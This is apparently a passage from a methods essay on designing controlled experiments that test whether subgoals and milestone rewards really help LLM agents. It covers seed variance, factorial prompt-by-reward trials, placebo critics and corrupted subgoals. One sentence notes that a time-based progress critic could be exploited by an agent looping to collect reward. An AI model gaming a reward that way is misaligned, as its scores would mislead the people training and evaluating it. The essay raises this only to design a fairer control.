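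Running each task several times reduces this noise. *OpenGameEval* gives every model 16 attempts per task. With 84 tasks, the smallest gap it can detect between models is 9.2 points if it compares them task by task and 18.3 points if it ignores this pairing. Pairing helps less with a single attempt per task, because luck on that attempt hides how hard the task is for each agent.

### Training the same agent twice

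Testing a trained model repeatedly shows how much its score varies from test to test. Training again with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training data and other chance events, produces a different model. Repeated tests of one model cannot remove the variation between training runs.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, changed only the seed and found that training variation was roughly twice as large as the variation the usual error bars measure. The paper compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

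How much results vary between seeds depends on the setting. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs on mathematics problems scored 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%. *DAGent* (2026), which trains agents to do online research, reports standard deviations below 1.6 points across three seeds. GiGPO's runs on ALFWorld varied more, with a spread of 3.6 points in the HiPER experiments. Agents may be especially sensitive to the seed because they collect their own training data, so chance differences early in training affect the data they learn from later.

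MiRA's main result, 43.0%, used five seeds, which probably averaged out some of the noise, but the table with the Gemma scores gives no spread between runs. The Llama scores have standard errors, but the WebRL version of Llama is a single released model, so its standard error of 1.1 points can only reflect variation between repeated tests of that model.

Three sources of noise affect the measured gap between two methods. Its variance is approximately

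$$\frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nks} + \frac{2\tau^2}{s}$$

with $n$ tasks, $k$ attempts per task and $s$ training runs per method. Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap varies between tasks, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a single attempt, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between training runs. The table assumes that $\omega^2 = 0.05$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\tau$ is 2.5 points, and it uses MiRA's cost of 580 GPU-hours per run.

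| Training runs | Tasks | Attempts per task | Margin of error on the gap | Training cost per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 1 | 10.3 points | 580 GPU-hours |
| 1 | 165 | 5 | 8.3 points | 580 GPU-hours |
| 1 | 812 | 1 | 7.7 points | 580 GPU-hours |
| 5 | 165 | 1 | 5.5 points | 2,900 GPU-hours |
| 5 | 812 | 1 | 3.7 points | 2,900 GPU-hours |

With one training run per method, the margin stays at about 7 points however many tasks and attempts the test includes. Testing takes little compute compared with training. One pass through WebArena-Lite took MiRA's developers about 40 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 5 GPU-hours. It therefore makes sense to test every trained model on all 812 tasks first, then use the remaining compute for more training runs.

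Using the same seeds for both methods can also help. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called VEPO on mathematics problems, using three shared seeds. For the smaller model, VEPO's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. These gains varied much less than the two methods' separate scores, which had standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6. Shared seeds may help less with agents, since their attempts diverge early.

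Researchers can also measure the noise by comparing a method with itself. *OpenGameEval* simulated five identical models and found typical gaps between best and worst of 2.3 points on one kind of task and 4.0 on another. In an experiment on subgoals, researchers could run the baseline twice with different seeds and distrust any gain no larger than the gap between the two runs.

### Crossing the prompt with the reward

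Subgoals can reach an agent as text in its prompt or as reward during training, and both can help for reasons that have nothing to do with their content. A factorial trial would train agents under all nine combinations of these conditions:

- The prompt contains no subgoals, the correct subgoals, or subgoals from another task.
- The agent gets no milestone reward, a reward for the correct milestones, or the same number of rewards at random points.

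The subgoals from another task should match the correct ones in number, length and website, so that they control for the extra text and the general suggestion to work in steps. But they can mislead the agent, as unsuitable plans misled coding agents. If an agent does better with correct subgoals than with misleading ones, but no better than with none, the trial shows only that misleading subgoals hurt performance.

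The number of random rewards also matters. If an attempt that reached three milestones gets three rewards at random steps, the agent can still learn which attempts got furthest, but not which steps were responsible. If every attempt gets five random rewards, as in BEACON's random-cut-point ablation, the agent learns almost nothing about either. Running both versions would show whether milestones help by ranking the attempts or by identifying the useful steps.

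*When to Re-Plan* (2026) added subgoals to a model as directions in its internal representations, rather than as text, and used random directions as a placebo. At the strength tested, the model's prediction error was 1.327 with learned directions, 1.230 with random ones and 1.227 with none, while different seeds changed the error by about 0.045. The random directions had almost no effect, so the harm came from what the learned directions contained and not from the added machinery. Without the placebo, the experiment could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

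Existing experiments on agents cover parts of the factorial trial. BEACON compares rewards based on correct milestones with rewards based on random ones, and HiPER tests a prompt that asks the agent to write its own subgoals, but neither tests all combinations of prompt and reward.

ScienceWorld would be a good place to run the full trial. It needs no teacher model to judge subgoals, and its success rates are low enough to leave room for improvement, unlike those on ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues trained BEACON on ScienceWorld in about ten hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, three runs of each combination would take about 2,160 GPU-hours, less than four runs of MiRA would take.

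The comparison between correct subgoals in the prompt and no subgoals would then pool nine runs on each side. The trial could also show whether prompts and rewards can substitute for each other, for example if milestone rewards no longer help an agent that already has a checklist. Testing this would take about four times as many runs as the first comparison for an effect of the same size, because it compares one difference with another.

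### A progress score that only measures time

MiRA's potential critic learns from short, successful attempts, and its milestone labels look a lot like a simple measure of how much of the attempt is over. Researchers could test whether the milestones matter by training a second critic on the same attempts with the label

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

where $t$ is the step and $T$ is the length of the attempt. Everything else would stay the same, including the filter, the size of the critic, its learning rate and the shaping weight of 0.3. The agent would still get a reward at every step, but the reward would contain no information about subgoals.

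If the agent with the time-based critic also reaches about 43%, the milestones are unnecessary, and MiRA could do without a teacher to write and check them. If the agent stays near the 35% that MiRA reached without the potential critic, the milestones probably produced the gain. The MiRA paper only compares results with and without the potential critic.

A critic trained on time labels reads the agent's past actions, so it could learn to count them and reward the agent for continuing, even in a loop. A milestone critic might then do better only because the time-label critic was easy to exploit. A fairer control would keep the milestone labels but take their timing from a different successful attempt of the same length. The labels would still rise unevenly but no longer match what happened in the attempt. Training both critics on unfiltered successes as well would show how much of the gain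 comes from the filter.

One check that needs no training is to compare attempts by the same model at the same task. Without this control, milestones can appear to predict success because agents complete more of them on easy tasks. *OpenGameEval* makes this comparison, measuring how many of the objects and scripts relevant to the task the agent inspected before changing them. The success rate was higher when the agent inspected all of them than when it inspected none, by 13.4 points on tasks that change the game's scene and 9.8 points on tasks that require only writing code.

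The researchers then compared this task-specific measure with a count of everything the agent had inspected, relevant or not. The simple count predicted success almost as well on the scene tasks, but only the task-specific measure remained predictive on the coding tasks. The same analysis on web tasks would show whether completed milestones predict success better than the number of different pages visited. *OpenGameEval* presents its results as associations, which can identify signals worth rewarding but cannot show that rewarding them works.

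### Giving the baseline the same help

MiRA's agent benefited from about 26,000 checks by Gemini 2.5 Pro in each training run, and WebRL's agent from none. A fair baseline would have the same teacher, the same computation and the same number of practice attempts, and could use the teacher in a way that involves no milestones:

- Gemini could check the final answer of each attempt. The six phases contain at most 2,400 attempts, so this would take less than a tenth of the checks that MiRA uses, and it would address the wrong answers that WebRL's judge accepts.
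- Gemini could score every step for how promising it looks, without a list of milestones.
- Gemini could attempt the tasks itself, and the agent could learn from its successes. This would help less, since Gemini completes only 23.0% of WebArena-Lite.

The test of ADMIRE on phone tasks is the closest published comparison. The larger agent completed nine more tasks with milestones than with GPT-4o scoring every step, a gap of about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the results as independent. A version in which GPT-4o only checked final answers would also have been useful.

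The baseline should also get the same extra data and as much tuning as the subgoal method. For example, WebRL's value critic could be pretrained on the same attempts at 1,237 tasks as MiRA's potential critic. *The Illusion of Diversity* includes a good example of a control with equal tuning, which keeps most of VEPO's features and its tuning budget but removes the ingredient that is supposed to help. The control scored 1.1 to 1.5 points below the full method, whose gain over GRPO was about 2.2 points, so about half or more of the gain depended on that ingredient.

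Researchers could also vary how much access each method has to a teacher. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) used a language model as a teacher only once, before training, to read 50 example solutions to crafting tasks in TextCraft and write a short program that splits any solution into subgoals. Two small models then learned to propose subgoals and to reach them, without further calls to the teacher. They succeeded on 56% of tasks, compared with 52% for ADaPT, which calls a language model throughout each task. If MiRA's milestones worked as well with one call per task as with a check at every step, its advantage would be harder to attribute to the amount of teacher feedback.

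For run-time checklists, the equivalent control is a plain agent given the same number of tokens, as in Tran and Kiela's comparison of planners with single passes.

### Training with subgoals and testing without them

A gain from subgoals might be a skill that the agent keeps or a form of support that it continues to need. Researchers could train one agent with subgoals in its prompt and one without, then test each agent both ways:

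| | Test without subgoals | Test with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| **Train without subgoals** | The baseline | A gain here comes from the reminder alone |
| **Train with subgoals** | A gain here is a lasting skill | A gain only here means that the agent depends on the list |

MiRA covers one condition of this design, because its agent gets milestone rewards in training but no milestones in the test. Testing its trained agent with a checklist on WebArena-Lite would take about 5 GPU-hours, plus the work of writing the lists. If the checklist didn't improve the results, training had probably already taught the agent what the list contains. HiPER's experiments include another condition, in which the untrained model did worse on ALFWorld when its prompt asked for subgoals.

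That drop illustrates a problem with the design. An agent may do badly with a checklist because it has never seen one, even if the checklist is useful. An agent that always trained with a checklist may also do badly without it because its input looks unfamiliar. A third agent, trained with subgoals in half of its tasks, would be familiar with both formats.

Researchers should also record whether the agent follows the list. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a good plan and carrying it out. A standard step-by-step agent with a plan completed 48% of ALFWorld tasks, and executors designed for each type of plan raised this to 92%. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised it from 36% to 44%. If adding a checklist to a standard agent gives disappointing results, the checklist may therefore not be at fault.

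### One frozen dataset with different labels

Hierarchical agents may learn better because they explore better. To rule this out, every agent should learn from the same stored attempts and collect no data during training. Researchers would make three copies of this dataset that differ only in their labels. One would have only the final outcomes, another would have correct subgoals, and the third would have subgoals at random cut points.

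A program like the one in *SCOPE* would be a practical way to write the labels, because it applies the same rule to every attempt and can check when each subgoal is complete. The experiment should include a single policy that writes the subgoal before each action, as well as a separate planner and executor. Otherwise, a gain from the subgoal text could look like a gain from using two policies.

The experiment would be most informative if researchers also varied how much of a route each example shows. In one version, every example would be a complete successful attempt. In others, they would cut the same attempts into halves or quarters, so the learner would have to combine pieces of different attempts to cover the whole route.

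If subgoals help by shortening the chain of updates or linking pieces of attempts, their benefit should grow as the attempts are cut into shorter pieces. If they help mainly by making actions easier to imitate, the benefit should be about the same at every length. Cutting the attempts also removes information about outcomes, so the agent without subgoals will get worse. The experiment should therefore measure how the gap between the agents changes with length, rather than either agent's score alone.

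*STO-RL* (2026) comes close to this design. It trains an agent offline to cross a simulated maze, using subgoals that a language model has written and put in order. Its ablation compares subgoals from four language models. The method worked with all four, although some included dead ends, and the order was mostly right. The ablation doesn't measure how much subgoals add on identical data. Studies by Seohong Park and colleagues did train simulated robots with and without a hierarchy on the same data. A similar test with language agents would have to keep the mixture of good and bad attempts fixed, because GLIDER's score depended so much on that mixture.

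### Whether the benefit grows with length

If subgoals solve a problem that long tasks create, they should help more as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues report that BEACON's gain over GRPO grows from 26% on short ALFWorld tasks to 74% on long ones. These are relative gains, and the pattern depends on the scale:

| Tasks | GRPO | BEACON | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
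| Short | 76.7% | 96.8% | 20.1 | 26% | 2.2 |
| Medium | 73.9% | 87.0% | 13.1 | 18% | 0.9 |
| Long | 53.5% | 92.9% | 39.4 | 74% | 2.4 |

A success rate near 100% has little room to rise. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, account for this, and on that scale the gain on long tasks is hardly larger than the gain on short ones. Researchers should therefore choose a scale before they see the results.

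A growing benefit also isn't specific to subgoals. Suppose that an agent cannot recover from mistakes, and some unrelated improvement, such as longer training, raises its reliability from 97% to 98% per step:

| Steps | Success at 97% per step | Success at 98% per step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 82% | 8 |
| 30 | 40% | 55% | 14 |
| 60 | 16% | 30% | 14 |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 9 |

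The gain nearly doubles between 10 and 30 steps, even though the improvement has nothing to do with planning. A good control is therefore an agent that has improved by the same amount on short tasks for a reason other than subgoals. If subgoals help with long tasks in particular, their gain should grow faster with task length than the control's.

Experiments should also vary the length of a task without changing the kind of task. ALFWorld does not do this, because its long tasks are all two-object tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a simple task in which the model receives a list of keys each turn, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. Researchers can change the number of turns and the number of keys per turn separately. In a household environment, the agent could put away one, two, four or eight objects of the same kind. Researchers should measure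 length by the number of steps in the shortest solution, because a stuck agent takes many steps even on a short task.

Sample size is also a problem. Detecting the difference between GiGPO's 79.5% and BEACON's 92.9% on long tasks with 80% power would take about 100 long tasks per method, and BEACON's test apparently included 14 or 28. Showing that the gain differs between short and long tasks would take considerably more tasks.

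### Perfect subgoals and corrupted ones

People who know the solutions to a set of tasks could write subgoals for them, and the environment could check whether the agent has completed each subgoal. The results would set an upper limit on what generated subgoals can achieve, so if the human-written subgoals didn't help the agent, there would be no point in looking for a better teacher.

But perfect subgoals also give the agent facts, such as which version of *The Chair* the user means. A control agent should therefore receive the same facts in its instructions without the division into steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses a perfect plan for a different purpose. It gives the model the plan and the knowledge it needs, so any remaining failures must come from carrying out the plan.

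Researchers could then corrupt the subgoals, for example by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of them. If the content of the subgoals matters, the success rate should fall steadily as more are replaced. Replacing subgoals is better than deleting them because deletion also changes the number of subgoals, as in BEACON's test with half of the milestones missing.

*Milestones over Outcome* (2026) varied the number of subgoals for a model that solves geometry problems. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 37.0% with rewards for all the subgoals and 33.5% with a reward for the final answer only. But on one benchmark of more general reasoning, the model did best when 30% of the subgoals were missing. More subgoals generally helped in this experiment, but the model worked on written problems and did not act in an environment.

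Wrong subgoals can be much worse than none. When Lu and colleagues swapped 25% of the item names in their subgoals, the agent completed only 9% of the TextCraft tasks, compared with 28% for an agent without subgoals. TextCraft requires exact ingredients, so one wrong name can ruin a recipe. A web agent might recover from a wrong subgoal more easily, but testing a full range of error rates would show how accurate a teacher has to be before its subgoals do more good than harm.

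How the subgoals are wrong also matters. For milestone rewards, researchers should corrupt the checker separately from the list of milestones. A checker that misses real progress gives the agent fewer rewards, while one that accepts false progress teaches it the wrong behaviour.

### What each view predicts

| Design | Explanation it tests | Prediction if the subgoals produce the gain | Prediction if something else does |
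|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals in the prompt crossed with milestone rewards | Extra text or more frequent rewards | Correct subgoals and rewards beat both the misplaced ones and none | Misplaced subgoals and rewards do as well as correct ones |
| A progress critic that learns only elapsed time | A reward at every step, learned from short successes | The agent stays near 35% | The agent reaches about 43% |
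| The same teacher, computation and practice for the baseline | The teacher's knowledge, extra data or better tuning | Milestones keep most of their lead | The lead mostly disappears |
| Training with subgoals and testing without them, and the reverse | Dependence on the list, or a lasting skill | Subgoals help in training, in testing or in both | No combination beats the baseline |
| One frozen dataset with different labels | Better exploration | The gain remains on identical data and grows as the routes get more fragmented | The gain disappears on identical data |
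| Tasks of one kind at several lengths | General improvement that looks larger on long tasks | The gain grows faster with length than an equal improvement from another source | Both gains grow at the same rate |
| Perfect and corrupted subgoals | A weak teacher, or a benefit that doesn't depend on content | Perfect subgoals help most, and the gain shrinks as errors increase | Perfect subgoals add little, or corrupted ones help just as much |
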